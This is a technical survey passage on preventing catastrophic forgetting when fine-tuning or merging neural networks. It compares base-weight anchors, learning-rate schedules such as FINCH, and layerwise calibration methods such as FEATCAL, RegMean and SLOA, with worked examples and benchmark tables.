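When weights are averaged regularly, training has enough time between averages to recover what the task needs most, but not to move far in the direction that affects the task only weakly. The effect is similar to that of a penalty, except that the weights keep moving back and forth. Soup-to-Go ends with an average, which is the point in the cycle where the model performs worst on the new task.

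A hard limit has no effect until the weights reach it. Suppose each gap in the example has length 1. With a limit of 1.2 on the total distance, training could close the strong gap completely and then two-thirds of the weak one before the limit stopped it. With a limit of 0.8, ORBIT would average about every 14 steps, and the weak direction would stay within 3% of the base. The right limit depends on how far the weights must move to learn the task, which is hard to know in advance. But a limit has the advantage of holding however large the task's gradients are, whereas a penalty strong enough for one task may be far too weak for another.

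A limit also adjusts when averaging happens. On Sports and Outdoors, ORBIT averaged often at first and later only about every 3,000 steps. This suits a task where most of the forgetting happens early, and it may explain ORBIT's small advantage over a fixed schedule.

### Learning rate as an implicit anchor

In a single linear layer, lowering the learning rate does not by itself preserve more base knowledge. Training for 500 steps at a rate of 0.001 produces almost exactly the same weights as 50 steps at 0.01. A lower rate keeps the weights closer to the base only if training stops when the layer fits the fine-tuning data less closely.

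Deep networks seem to behave differently. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four base language models, each with about a billion weights, on conversations with an assistant. Among models that had fitted the new data equally well, as measured by training loss, those trained at higher learning rates scored lower on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had rotated further from those of the base model.

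Rofin and colleagues explain this by looking at individual steps. Rotation grows in proportion to step size, but the improvement in the loss grows more slowly. For example, if a step of size s rotates the features by s and lowers the loss from 1 to (1 − s)², a step of 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.75, using 0.67 units of rotation per unit of improvement. A step of 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.19, using only 0.53 units of rotation per unit of improvement. Many small steps can therefore reach the same loss with less change to the features.

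Whether a step is small depends on the base model. Rofin and colleagues found that models become more sensitive to weight changes late in pretraining, when developers lower the learning rate, and that these later checkpoints forget more when fine-tuned at a given rate. They recommend the lowest rate that does not hurt performance on the new task. But their comparison uses training loss, so it does not measure how much a low rate reduces performance on new examples.

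In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions, software tool use and US bar exam questions, then tested nine kinds of earlier ability, including programming, mathematics and refusing harmful requests. For tool use, a run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches (fewer examples per step) scored 1.03 points lower on the new task than the best run, but 9.27 points higher on the earlier abilities. In chemistry, the settings with the best combined result gained 34.6 points on the new task and lost 1.4 on the earlier abilities. Choosing the settings by chemistry accuracy alone increased the gain by only 2.2 points but increased the loss by 7.1 points.

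The bar exam was harder. The settings with the best combined result gained 23.3 points but lost 9.9 on earlier abilities, and no setting that kept the loss below 3 points gained more than 7.3. Self-distillation did better, gaining 18.5 points within the same limit. In that method, the model learns from its own answers, guided by a slowly changing copy of itself that has seen the correct solution.

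The lower learning rates may not have worked by keeping the weights closer to the base. Joshi and colleagues measured how far the weights had moved in three ways and found no noticeable difference between the runs that forgot catastrophically and those that did not. Verma and colleagues did find that text scores fell as sign dissimilarity rose, but they compared checkpoints from a single run, while Joshi and colleagues compared different learning rates and batch sizes. Distance may therefore track forgetting within one training recipe but predict it poorly across recipes. Kleiman and colleagues' results also suggest this. The Pythia model that trained on some of the old mathematics data ended 82.2 from its starting point, nearly as far as the one that forgot everything, yet it still scored 33% on GSM8K.

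### Changing the learning rate as training goes on

Developers can also vary the learning rate during training. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, propose a schedule called FINCH, which sets

η = η_base / √(recent training loss)

up to a maximum of 0.00005. A loss of 4 gives half the base rate, and a loss of 0.25 gives twice the base rate. The model thus takes small steps while the new data are unfamiliar and larger ones once it fits them better.

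To a first approximation, one training step changes the model's loss on old tasks by at most a constant times the learning rate times the size of the gradient. Prashant and colleagues show that the gradient's size is at most a constant times the square root of the training loss. Dividing the learning rate by that square root therefore gives the same bound on the change at every step. The actual change may be far smaller than the bound, however. The proof also covers plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW, whose steps depend much less on the size of the gradient.

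The FINCH experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, and Llama-3-8B. Each model learned chemistry, facts about invented authors, and how to follow instructions in Galician, which makes six settings. The first two columns below are for Qwen3-4B learning about the authors. The last column is the sum, over all six settings, of the average change on four general tests.

| Method | Accuracy on new facts | Average change on general tests | Total change, six settings |
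|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 | −61.9 |
| L2 penalty toward the base | 83.5% | −5.4 | −59.4 |
| Low fixed learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | −4.9 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | −3.9 |

A low fixed rate prevented most of the forgetting, but the model learned far fewer of the new facts. FINCH did not have this drawback. It also reduced the loss of truthfulness, which the four general tests do not measure. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers over common misconceptions, Qwen3-4B's score fell by 13.9 points with ordinary fine-tuning, 12.0 with the L2 penalty and 2.6 with FINCH.

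As in Verma and colleagues' experiments, the L2 penalty had little chance to do well. Prashant and colleagues fixed its strength at 0.001 and chose its learning rate only by accuracy on the new task, whereas they chose the low fixed learning rate to keep forgetting below two points. The table therefore compares a learning rate tuned to prevent forgetting with an L2 penalty that was not.

Other optimiser settings can have a similar effect. Adam divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients plus a small constant, ε. A weight with tiny but consistent gradients can therefore move as fast as one that matters a lot for the new task. This happens to the output weights of words that never appear in the new data, because each training step makes every wrong word slightly less likely. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting in language models to these weights.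 Raising ε only for the output layer shrinks these updates. In seven settings, this removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting without harming the new task.

### What an explicit anchor adds

The best evidence that an anchor can do more than a low learning rate is Verma and colleagues' run with the very loose limit. The model lost its text abilities at the same learning rate that worked well with a tighter limit. The recommendation task is an extreme case, though, with training runs of up to 200,000 steps on sequences that look nothing like ordinary text. Joshi and colleagues trained for only two passes through their data, and in two of their three tasks a well-chosen learning rate left little forgetting for an anchor to prevent.

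The length of training may explain part of this difference. A low learning rate only slows the drift from the base, whereas a penalty or a limit still holds after any number of steps. An anchor may also allow faster training. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that models can keep their earlier abilities at high learning rates if training also includes text they generated before the update. That method anchors the model's behaviour rather than its weights, and most of the experiments used very small models, with up to 46 million weights.

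None of these studies of language models varies both the learning rate and the strength of a penalty that keeps the model close to the base, so they cannot show how much an anchor adds once the rate is well chosen. Joshi and colleagues did not try an anchor on the bar exam, which would be a good test because no learning rate there gave both a large gain and a small loss.

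## How is a base anchor used when a merged model is calibrated on few examples?

Fine-tuning starts at the base weights and risks moving too far from them. A merged model's weights have already moved away from the base, and calibration changes them again using only a few examples per task. *FEATCAL*, released in May 2026, calculates the new weights directly, without gradient descent, and adds no parts to the network. It needs the base model, the merged model, the experts and a calibration set.

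### Feature drift

The method is designed to reduce feature drift, the difference between a layer's output in the merged model and in an expert when both models receive the same input. This drift combines local mismatch, which comes from the layer's own weights, with drift carried over from earlier layers.

Suppose each layer only multiplies its input by a number. The expert's two layers multiply by 2 and 3, and the merged model's layers multiply by 1.5 and 2.5. For an input of 1, the expert outputs 2 and then 6, while the merged model outputs 1.5 and then 3.75, so the final drift is −2.25. If the merged second layer had received the expert's 2, it would have output 5 instead of 6, so the local mismatch is −1. The other −1.25 is inherited, because the first layer's output was 0.5 too low and the second layer multiplied that error by 2.5.

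Each transformer block adds its output to its input, so errors from earlier blocks carry forward. Later layers may shrink or amplify them. Small errors often do no harm, because a merged classifier keeps the expert's top choice as long as every score shifts by less than half the gap between the expert's top two scores.

Feature drift measures the merged model's distance from the experts. Reducing it makes the merged model behave more like each expert on that expert's task, including any unwanted behavior the expert learned in fine-tuning. The base model's weights enter the calculation only through the anchor.

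### Calibrating one layer after another

*FEATCAL* works through the network from the first layer to the last. At each layer it does three things:

1. It runs the calibration inputs through the partly calibrated model and through the matching expert, and records what reaches the layer in each.
2. It uses the expert's weights to compute target outputs.
3. It solves for new weights, puts them in place and moves on.

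The targets involve a compromise. A layer could aim for exactly what the expert outputs, but its own input already contains inherited drift, so it would have to correct the mistakes of all the layers before it. *FEATCAL* therefore applies the expert's weights to a mixture of the two recorded inputs:

X_target = αX_expert + (1 − α)X_current

In the example, suppose calibration has moved the first layer from 1.5 to 1.8. The second layer now receives 1.8, while the expert's second layer receives 2. With α = 1, the target is 6, which requires a weight of 3.33, more than the expert's 3. With α = 0, the target is 5.4, which the expert's weight of 3 produces, so the error inherited from the first layer remains. With α = 0.3, the setting used in the main CLIP experiments, the weight is 3.1. Accuracy on CLIP was best at small and medium values of α and fell when α reached 1.

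The anchor is the mixture of merged and base weights described earlier. The merged part keeps the benefits of merging and limits overfitting to the calibration set, while the base "can contain knowledge that a small calibration set does not cover". The new weights are

W = (Σᵢ ωᵢWᵢCᵢ + λW_anchor)(Σᵢ ωᵢGᵢ + λI)⁻¹

where the sums run over the experts and Wᵢ is the weight matrix of expert i. Gᵢ is the second-moment matrix of the inputs that currently reach the layer for task i, and Cᵢ is the average product of the target inputs and the current inputs. The factor ωᵢ divides by the overall size of Gᵢ, so that a task with large activations doesn't dominate. Apart from these additions, this is the single-layer ridge formula from before, so the anchor again supplies the weights in directions that no task covers.

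### Results on the experts' own tasks

The main test uses eight copies of CLIP ViT-B/32, each fine-tuned on one image task. *FEATCAL* calibrates four merges of these copies, using 256 images per task and the same settings throughout.

| How the experts were merged | Merged | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 66.3% | 83.2% |
| Task arithmetic | 67.5% | 85.5% |
| AdaMerging, which learns a scale for each layer | 82.7% | 88.1% |
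| Cheng and colleagues' data-free method | 84.5% | 88.8% |

The pretrained base scores 48.2% on these tasks. The separate experts average 90.3%, and one model trained on all eight tasks reaches 88.6%. Calibration thus closes about four-fifths of the gap between task arithmetic and the experts. Two earlier methods, Surgery and ProbSurgery, train small modules to correct the merged model's final features. They raise task arithmetic's score to 77.0% and 78.8%, respectively.

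The last column is also the best evidence in these experiments that the anchor matters. Because the update is computed by a formula with no starting point, the merged weights affect it mainly through the anchor, though they also influence some of the inputs recorded within each layer and the few weights that calibration leaves unchanged. The experts and settings are the same in every row, yet the results differ by up to 5.6 points. So even 256 pictures per task don't determine much of what matters for the experts' own tasks, and a better merge supplies better values for what remains. These results are weak evidence about the base's other abilities, because the anchor in these runs lies on the far side of the merged weights from the base.

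Calibration also works for text. On a small version of FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned language model, it raises the average over eight language tasks from 78.9% to 85.2%. The base model averages 75.7%.

### Why eight examples go so far

The method needs very little data. The table shows average accuracy on the eight CLIP tasks after task arithmetic, which scores 67.5% without calibration.

| Examples per task | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
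|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FEATCAL* | 82.9% | 84.4% | 85.2% | 85.5% |
| Surgery | 66.2% | 69.9% | 74.9% | 77.8% |
| ProbSurgery | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.7% | 80.7% |

Calibrating on eight pictures per task gains 15.4 points, compared with 18 points for 512. The comparison with the other two methods is loose because they take their calibration pictures from a different part of the data. Still, with eight pictures, both of those methods leave the model worse than it was without calibration.

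One reason is that each picture supplies many inputs. This version of CLIP turns a picture into 50 tokens, so 64 pictures give every layer 3,200 inputs. Most of its layers have 768 input directions, and the widest have 3,072. Many directions will still have little energy because tokens from the same picture resemble each other, but the anchor supplies the weights in those directions. By contrast, Surgery and ProbSurgery have to learn a new module from the same few pictures.

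The quality of the calibration examples matters more than their number. When the 256 calibration pictures per task contained noise, motion blur or fog, accuracy on clean test pictures was between 74.2% and 76.6%. Eight clean pictures per task gave higher accuracy. Presumably the damaged pictures activate different directions inside the network, so the formula fits the experts' behaviour in directions that matter less for clean pictures.

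### What happened to Llama's abilities

CLIP's base is weak on the eight image tasks, so calibrating for them mostly means recovering what the experts learned. The Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct experiment is more informative about forgetting, because its instruction-tuned base already does well on every test. The model being calibrated is the merged Llama model described earlier, which combines experts for mathematics, programming and instruction following, and the anchor is half base and half merged weights.

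| Test | Base | Merged | Calibrated | Instruction expert alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 48.6 | 49.0 | 47.6 | 52.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.5 | 85.6 | 84.5 | 85.3 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 62.2 | 62.8 | 59.8 | 67.1 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 63.0 | 61.6 | 62.7 | 63.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 72.8 | about 45 | 60.8 | 72.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 80.9 | 76.9 | 79.5 | 78.8 |
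| Average | 68.5 | 63.5 | 65.8 | 70.0 |

Calibration raises the average by 2.3 points, and all of the gain comes from IFEval. The average over the other five tests falls from about 67.2 to 66.8. The calibrated model beats the unmerged base only on GSM8K, and it does worse overall than the instruction expert, which needs no merging. On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, calibration raises the average from 60.1 to 62.1, which is one point above the base but half a point below the instruction expert.

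The other two experts lower the merged model's IFEval score. The mathematics expert scores only 15.5 on IFEval and the programming expert 43.8, so merging their task vectors also adds a lot of forgetting. Calibration recovers a little more than half of the lost score.

The base anchor may explain this gain, but the experiment allows at least two other explanations. The instruction expert follows instructions about as well as the base does, so the calibration targets alone could have restored the ability if the calibration set included instruction-following examples. *FEATCAL* does not specify the calibration data for the Llama runs. The gain could also come from smaller task vectors. The merged model adds 0.3 of each task vector to the base, so an anchor halfway between the base and the merged model adds 0.15. If a plain merge at that scale scored as well on IFEval, calibration would have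 contributed nothing there, but there is no such run for comparison.

ARC-Challenge comes closest to testing an ability that nobody fine-tuned for, since none of the three experts specialises in it. The merged model lost 4.0 points on it, and calibration recovered 2.6, which put the calibrated model above all three experts. This is the result one would hope for from an anchor that includes the base, but the gain is small and on only one test, and the same doubts apply.

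*FEATCAL* does not test abilities outside its benchmark tasks, even in the appendices. One experiment varies the share of base weights in the anchor, but it measures accuracy only on the eight CLIP tasks that also supplied the calibration images. The claim that the base term preserves knowledge missing from the calibration set therefore motivates the design but has not been shown. Calibrating this CLIP model takes under a minute, so one could quickly check the claim by calibrating the same merge with a base anchor, a merged anchor and an anchor of zero, then testing all three on ImageNet, where Ilharco and colleagues found large losses after fine-tuning.

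### Methods that pull toward the experts

Several related methods use the same kind of formula without an explicit base term. The oldest is RegMean, which sets each layer to

W = (Σᵢ WᵢGᵢ)(Σᵢ Gᵢ)⁻¹

Sun and colleagues compared their own formula with this direct one, which has no anchor. When there is a direction that no task covers, the matrix in the direct formula has no inverse.

RegMean's usual remedy is to multiply every off-diagonal entry of each Gᵢ by 0.9. Suppose two inputs to a layer are always equal, and each has an average square of 1. The direction in which they rise together has g = 2, and the direction in which they differ has g = 0. The adjustment changes these values to 1.9 and 0.1, so the uncovered direction now counts a little, as if the data had contained a few inputs there. *CrossMean* (Eliasof, 2026) shows that the adjustment amounts to a penalty that pulls the merged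 weights toward each expert's weights. In directions that no task covers, the merged weights are a weighted average of the experts' weights.

RegMean with its usual adjustment should therefore largely avoid the problem that Sun and colleagues found in the plain formula, where the pseudoinverse sets the merged weights to zero in directions the calibration data doesn't cover. Eliasof's version includes a small ridge term that pulls the weights toward zero, but this pull is roughly a thousand times weaker than the pull toward the experts. It determines the result only for an input feature that is always zero in the calibration data.

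RegMean's successors mainly change where the layer inputs come from. RegMean records each layer's inputs in the separate experts, but in the merged model each layer receives the outputs of other merged layers. Buzzega, Salami and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges*, found that this mismatch increases sharply with depth and is worse in the larger of two CLIP models. Their method, Chain of Merges, records the inputs again after merging each layer. RegMean++ does this once per transformer block.

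Chain of Merges also gives more weight to experts that seem to have moved far from the base, estimating this from how strongly a layer's inputs correlate with one another. Buzzega and colleagues argue that those experts' tasks are the most fragile, while tasks close to pretraining can rely on knowledge already in the base. The base's knowledge therefore matters to the method, but the formula has no term that holds the weights near the base.

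Like *FEATCAL*, *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (Maurya, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the concern that a small calibration set leaves many of the weights undetermined. Its method, SLOA, explicitly penalizes distance from each expert rather than from the base.

SLOA also measures that distance using the product of an attention head's query and key matrices, rather than each matrix separately. An attention head, the part of a transformer that determines which tokens to draw on, uses these two matrices only through their product, so changes to them can cancel out, as in the earlier example of two linear layers. SLOA does not penalise changes that cancel out, because they leave the product the same. In models such as Llama 2, which build token positions into this step, Maurya and colleagues treat the query and key matrices separately but still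 use the product of the value and output matrices.

| Method | Where it records inputs | What makes the matrix invertible | Uncovered directions move toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegMean | Experts | Off-diagonal entries × 0.9, tiny ridge | Weighted average of experts |
| RegMean++ | Merged model, once per block | Same, in Eliasof's experiments | Weighted average of experts |
| Chain of Merges (language experiments) | Merged model, at every layer | Off-diagonal entries × 0.95, pseudoinverse | Weighted average of experts |
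| CrossMean | Merged model and experts | Off-diagonal entries × 0.9, tiny ridge | Roughly the average of experts |
| SLOA | Merged model and experts | Penalty toward each expert | Weighted average of experts |
| *FEATCAL* | Merged model and experts | λI | Chosen mixture of merged and base weights |

The last column exaggerates the difference between these methods, because the experts share a base. The plain average of N experts is

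W_base + (τ₁ + … + τ_N)/N

The average of eight experts is the base plus an eighth of each task vector, so pulling a merged model toward that average pulls it toward a point fairly near the base. With more experts, the average contains less of each task vector. In its CLIP runs with task arithmetic, *FEATCAL* uses an anchor that contains 0.6 of each task vector. This anchor is further from the base than the average is, even though the base appears in the anchor's formula.

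The methods also differ in the target they set for each layer. We can compare these targets using *FEATCAL*'s mixing factor α. Chain of Merges applies the expert's weights to the merged model's inputs, which corresponds to α = 0. SLOA uses the expert's actual output, which corresponds to α = 1. CrossMean averages three targets, one at α = 0, one at α = 1, and one from a network halfway between the merged model and the expert, so it is close to α = 0.5.

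Eliasof's results favour an α between 0 and 1. On four language tasks with BERT, an older text model, RegMean scored 66.9 with 256 examples per task. Recording the inputs in the merged model while keeping α at 0 lowered the score to 64.0, and CrossMean raised it to 72.0. *FEATCAL*'s results on CLIP also favour a mixture. But the best target may depend on the rest of the method, since SLOA does well at α = 1 with a penalty that keeps the merged model near the experts.

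### Does the choice of anchor affect accuracy?

On the experts' own tasks, quite different anchors give similar results. *FEATCAL* and Maurya and colleagues both merge CLIP experts on sets of 8, 14 and 20 tasks, with 256 images per task. Their scores for a plain average of the experts differ by at most 0.1 points, so their results seem comparable.

| Tasks merged | *FEATCAL*, after task arithmetic | SLOA | RegMean++ |
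|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.5% | 84.9% | 84.4% |
| 14 | 81.5% | 81.9% | 80.1% |
| 20 | 79.4% | 80.1% | 74.5% |

*FEATCAL* and SLOA score within a percentage point of each other, although one pulls toward a point beyond the merged weights and the other toward the experts. They also differ in several other ways that might offset one another, so their similar scores don't prove that the anchor is unimportant. *FEATCAL* reaches 83.5% on the 20 tasks when it starts from Cheng and colleagues' merge instead of task arithmetic, so a better merged model helps there too.

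Eliasof's experiments also weaken one argument for a base anchor. Sun and colleagues' method, which keeps the base weights in directions the calibration examples don't cover, beat RegMean by nearly seven points in their own tests on a large CLIP model. Eliasof ran both methods with 256 images per task, applying RegMean to every linear layer with its usual adjustment. Sun and colleagues' method scored 89.6% to RegMean's 89.1% on the same size of model, and RegMean led by 0.1 points on the smallest. With that many images, keeping the base weights seems to help on the experts' tasks little more than averaging the experts does.

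The difference may be larger with fewer examples, but Eliasof's tests of calibration size on BERT start at 256 per task. Increasing that to 2,048 raised RegMean's score only from 66.9 to 67.0 and CrossMean's from 72.0 to 73.3. Maurya and colleagues report that SLOA keeps improving with more than 256 examples. None of these results is for RegMean with eight examples and its usual adjustment, which would be the closest comparison with *FEATCAL*.

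The main experiments for these methods, like those in *FEATCAL*, measure accuracy on the tasks the experts were trained for. Even the language-model test in Maurya and colleagues could not have revealed much forgetting. They merged mathematics, programming and instruction-following experts built on Llama-2-7B, a raw pretrained model. SLOA averaged 48.2 on the three matching tests, compared with 46.5 for RegMean++. The base model averaged 8.4 and solved none of the programming problems, so its scores could hardly have fallen. Any damage from the merge to its factual knowledge or its command of other languages would not have affected the score.

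## Which reference point should the weights be pulled toward?

The calibrated weights equal the anchor in any direction that the calibration data do not cover, so choosing the anchor means choosing which model's response to keep in those directions. The candidates are zero, the base weights, the merged weights, a blend of base and merged weights, and a point beyond the merged weights on the side away from the base.

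The earlier two-input layer shows how much the choice can matter. Its base weights are (1, 1), its expert's are (3, 5), and the calibration inputs cover only the first direction. Suppose now that merging has added half of the task vector to the base, giving (2, 3). With λ = 1, the single-layer formula gives these results:

| Anchor | Anchor weights | Calibrated weights | Output on (2, 0), in the data | Output on (0, 1), not in the data |
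|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | (2.4, 0) | 4.8 | 0 |
| Base (ρ = 0) | (1, 1) | (2.6, 1) | 5.2 | 1 |
| Blend (ρ = 0.5) | (1.5, 2) | (2.7, 2) | 5.4 | 2 |
| Merged (ρ = 1) | (2, 3) | (2.8, 3) | 5.6 | 3 |
| Beyond merged (ρ = 2) | (3, 5) | (3, 5) | 6 | 5 |

The base anchor protects what the model could do before the update. With ρ = 2, the anchor happens to be the expert, so it protects what the expert learned from training data that the calibration sample missed. The merged anchor keeps some of both, but its output of 3 matches neither model. An anchor of zero protects neither the base model's abilities nor the expert's.

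The best choice depends on the inputs the model will receive later. Suppose a fraction q of future inputs along the uncovered direction belong to the expert's task, where the right output is 5, and the rest need an older ability, where the right output is 1. The response with the lowest average squared error is then 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. The anchor's second weight is 1 + 2ρ, so the best ρ is 2q. If a quarter of the inputs belong to the expert's task, ρ should be 0.5, and if all do, it should be 2. In a real network, q is unknown and surely differs between directions, while ρ is usually one number for the whole model.

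### Pulling away from the base

*FEATCAL* uses ρ = 2 for CLIP and FLAN-T5 and ρ = 0.5 for Llama. With ρ = 2, the anchor is 2W_merged − W_base, so the base weights enter with a minus sign. Rearranging the general formula makes the effect clearer:

W_anchor = W_base + ρ(W_merged − W_base)

The blend coefficient multiplies everything that merging added to the base, so after task arithmetic the anchor contains 0.6 of each task vector in the CLIP runs but only 0.15 in the Llama runs.

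*FEATCAL*'s coverage argument for including the base supports only a ρ below 1. With ρ = 2, the response in an uncovered direction is twice as far from the base model's response as the merged model's is. An old ability that depends on this direction would be safer if the formula left out the base.

Another argument for ρ = 2 is that it keeps more of the experts' knowledge. Task arithmetic keeps only 0.3 of what each expert changed. If Cheng and colleagues are right that an expert's changes lie mostly along the inputs it saw in fine-tuning, then in a direction that only traffic-sign pictures use, the other seven task vectors are close to zero, and the merged weights contain just 0.3 of the traffic-sign expert's change. If the calibration sample also misses that direction, the traffic-sign task would do best with the whole change, and ρ = 2 gets closer to that by keeping 0.6.

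The results on CLIP fit this account. *FEATCAL* varied ρ for two merges, one from task arithmetic and one from Cheng and colleagues' method. Moving the reference point moderately beyond the merged weights raised accuracy for both, but moving it much further lowered accuracy, especially for Cheng and colleagues' merge. Their method starts from the full sum of the task vectors, so its merged weights probably already contain most of each expert's change, and a large ρ would overshoot sooner.

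The main CLIP results also compare two anchors along the same line. With ρ = 2, the anchor for a plain average of eight experts contains 0.25 of each task vector, compared with 0.6 for task arithmetic. After calibration, the average scores 2.3 points lower than task arithmetic. With 20 experts, the average's anchor contains only 0.1 of each task vector, and the gap grows to 5.7 points.

All these scores come from the experts' own tasks, which is the case where q is 1. *FEATCAL* leaves developers to choose ρ on a validation set. If that set contains only the experts' tasks, a large ρ will score better even when other abilities suffer.

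The Llama runs may use 0.5 because Llama's instruction-tuned base already does well on the tests, while two of the three experts do badly on most of them. Averaged over the six tests, the base scores 68.5, the programming expert 53.4 and the mathematics expert 42.1. Using a smaller share of those experts' task vectors could therefore raise the scores that a developer would use to choose ρ. On CLIP and FLAN-T5, by contrast, the base does much worse than the experts on their own tasks. The three settings therefore follow how good the base already was at the tasks, and the same values could have been chosen even if uncovered knowledge played no part. A sweep of ρ on Llama that also tested unrelated abilities would help to settle this, but *FEATCAL* varied ρ only on CLIP.

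### Zero

Ordinary weight decay pulls weights toward zero, though developers rarely choose zero as a reference on purpose. In the image-reconstruction experiments of *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, a decay strength of 0.0001 or more during fine-tuning made training fail at every learning rate tried. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) found similar harm in networks that classify textures. Pulling a randomly initialised network toward zero narrowed the gap between its training and test accuracy but lowered test accuracy, in some cases almost to zero.

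The same experiments also tested a more meaningful anchor, weights that implement a scattering transform (a hand-designed bank of image filters). Pulling a randomly initialised network toward this anchor helped, but a network that also started training there generalised better, probably because it had less far to move. This agrees with the earlier evidence that a deep network should start from its anchor.

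Pulling weights toward zero can also pull a model toward its base, depending on which weights are pulled. LoRA, a popular way to fine-tune with fewer resources, freezes the original weights W and trains two small matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W. Shrinking B and A therefore moves the layer back toward W. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) used this pull while training a video-search model to handle questions about time. It raised accuracy on general searches from 54.7% to 56.6% but lowered accuracy on hard time-sensitive searches from 57.8% to 56.4%. In a single run, a pull one-tenth as strong gave 56.5% and 58.1%, respectively, so a weaker pull may be enough to get most of the benefit.

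### When the base suits the new task badly

Li and colleagues' good results with L2-SP came from new tasks that resembled the pretraining data. In *Rethinking binary hyperparameters for deep transfer learning for image classification*, Plested, Shen and Gedeon (2021) tested less favourable cases. They fine-tuned Inception v4, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, to classify everyday objects, textures, car models and aircraft models. They also tried pulling the lower layers toward their pretrained values and the upper layers toward zero. Lower layers tend to detect general features such as edges, while upper layers are more specialised.

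| Setting | Caltech (objects) | Textures | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers toward zero | 83.7% | 77.3% | 94.6% | 93.8% |
| All pretrained layers toward the base | 84.5% | 78.3% | 94.4% | 93.3% |
| Best split between base and zero | 84.5% (all toward the base) | 78.3% | 94.6% | 93.9% |
| Best setting after tuning other choices too | 84.5% | 78.9% | 94.9% | 94.5% |

Pulling every pretrained layer toward the base helped on objects and textures but hurt slightly on cars (0.2 points) and aircraft (0.5 points). Splitting the anchor removed these losses, but it did not clearly beat plain weight decay on cars or aircraft. On cars, the best pull strength was 100 times higher when the pull applied only to the ten lower layers, which suggests that constraining the upper layers caused the harm.

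For cars and aircraft, Plested and colleagues got the best results with no pull toward the base and a smaller learning rate for the eight lowest layers than for the rest. The smaller rate probably also kept those layers closer to their pretrained values, so the results are still consistent with protecting lower layers more than upper ones.

They suggest deciding in advance by training a new final layer on top of the frozen pretrained network, training another copy of the whole network from random weights, and comparing their accuracy. On cars, training from scratch was more accurate (92.7% versus 64.2%), so the pretrained features were a poor fit. On textures, the frozen features were more accurate (74.6% versus 66.8%), although pictures of textures look quite unlike ImageNet's photographs of objects. A standard measure of similarity between datasets was a poor guide.

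Plested and colleagues measured accuracy only on the new task and did not retest the networks on ImageNet, so a developer who wants to preserve old abilities might accept half a point less accuracy on aircraft.

*TLDChoiceNet* (2026) suggests why anchoring does more harm when the pretraining data fit the new task poorly. It found that weights moved further during fine-tuning in such cases, so a penalty on distance interferes more. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) adds to the case for leaving some layers free. It found that L2-SP worked substantially better when applied only to the hidden layer and not to the output weights.

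For language models, *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) describes a stricter version that freezes the bottom layers at their base values and trains only the others. The argument for it, from Zheng and colleagues, is that the first training steps disrupt the link between the model's knowledge and its tasks, which is mostly in the bottom layers.

### Raw pretrained or instruction-tuned weights

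A chat model has at least two earlier checkpoints that could serve as the base. The experiments described so far differ in which checkpoint they use. Verma and colleagues pulled the weights toward an instruction-tuned Gemma, and *FEATCAL* used an instruction-tuned Llama, although its tables label that model "Base". Maurya and colleagues built on raw Llama 2. Kleiman and colleagues mostly used a model they had already fine-tuned on an earlier task.

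Pretrained and instruction-tuned checkpoints have different strengths. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, compared both versions of seven models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Instruction tuning raised accuracy for some models and lowered it for others, but it made every model far more overconfident. For Gemma-3-12B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.02 to 0.53. The instruction-tuned models were better at following instructions.

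So a pull toward the raw weights might restore well-calibrated confidence but weaken instruction following. If *FEATCAL* had used raw Llama weights as its base, with ρ still at 0.5, the anchor would have contained only half of what instruction tuning changed. For most updates to a chat model, the instruction-tuned checkpoint is the natural anchor because it has the abilities users expect to keep.

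Hu and colleagues also tried weights past the instruction-tuned ones, in the direction away from the raw weights, and performance collapsed. This is compatible with the gains from ρ = 2 on CLIP, because the CLIP anchor still includes only 0.6 of each expert's change, while a point past the instruction-tuned weights includes more than the full change from instruction tuning.

### Learning on one checkpoint and adding to another

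A developer can also compute an update from the raw weights and apply it to the instruction-tuned ones. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, fine-tune the raw pretrained model and then add the change to the instruction-tuned model:

W_new = W_instruct + (W_raw after tuning − W_raw)

They justify this by the similarity of the two checkpoints. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average difference between them is only about 3% of the average size of a weight. The method has no penalty, but it has two reference points. Training starts from the raw weights, and the final model keeps the instruction-tuned weights wherever the update is zero.

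The two-input layer shows what this protects. Let the raw weights be (1, 1) and the instruction-tuned weights (1.5, 2). The data cover only the first direction and are fit by a first weight of 3. Tuning the instruction-tuned layer directly gives (3, 2), which removes the 0.5 that instruction tuning had added to the first weight. Tuning the raw layer gives an update of (2, 0), and adding this to the instruction-tuned weights gives (3.5, 2). This keeps the 0.5, but the layer now outputs 7 on the input (2, 0), where the target is 6. Both methods leave the second weight at 2, so they differ only in the covered direction, where an ordinary anchor gives the least protection.

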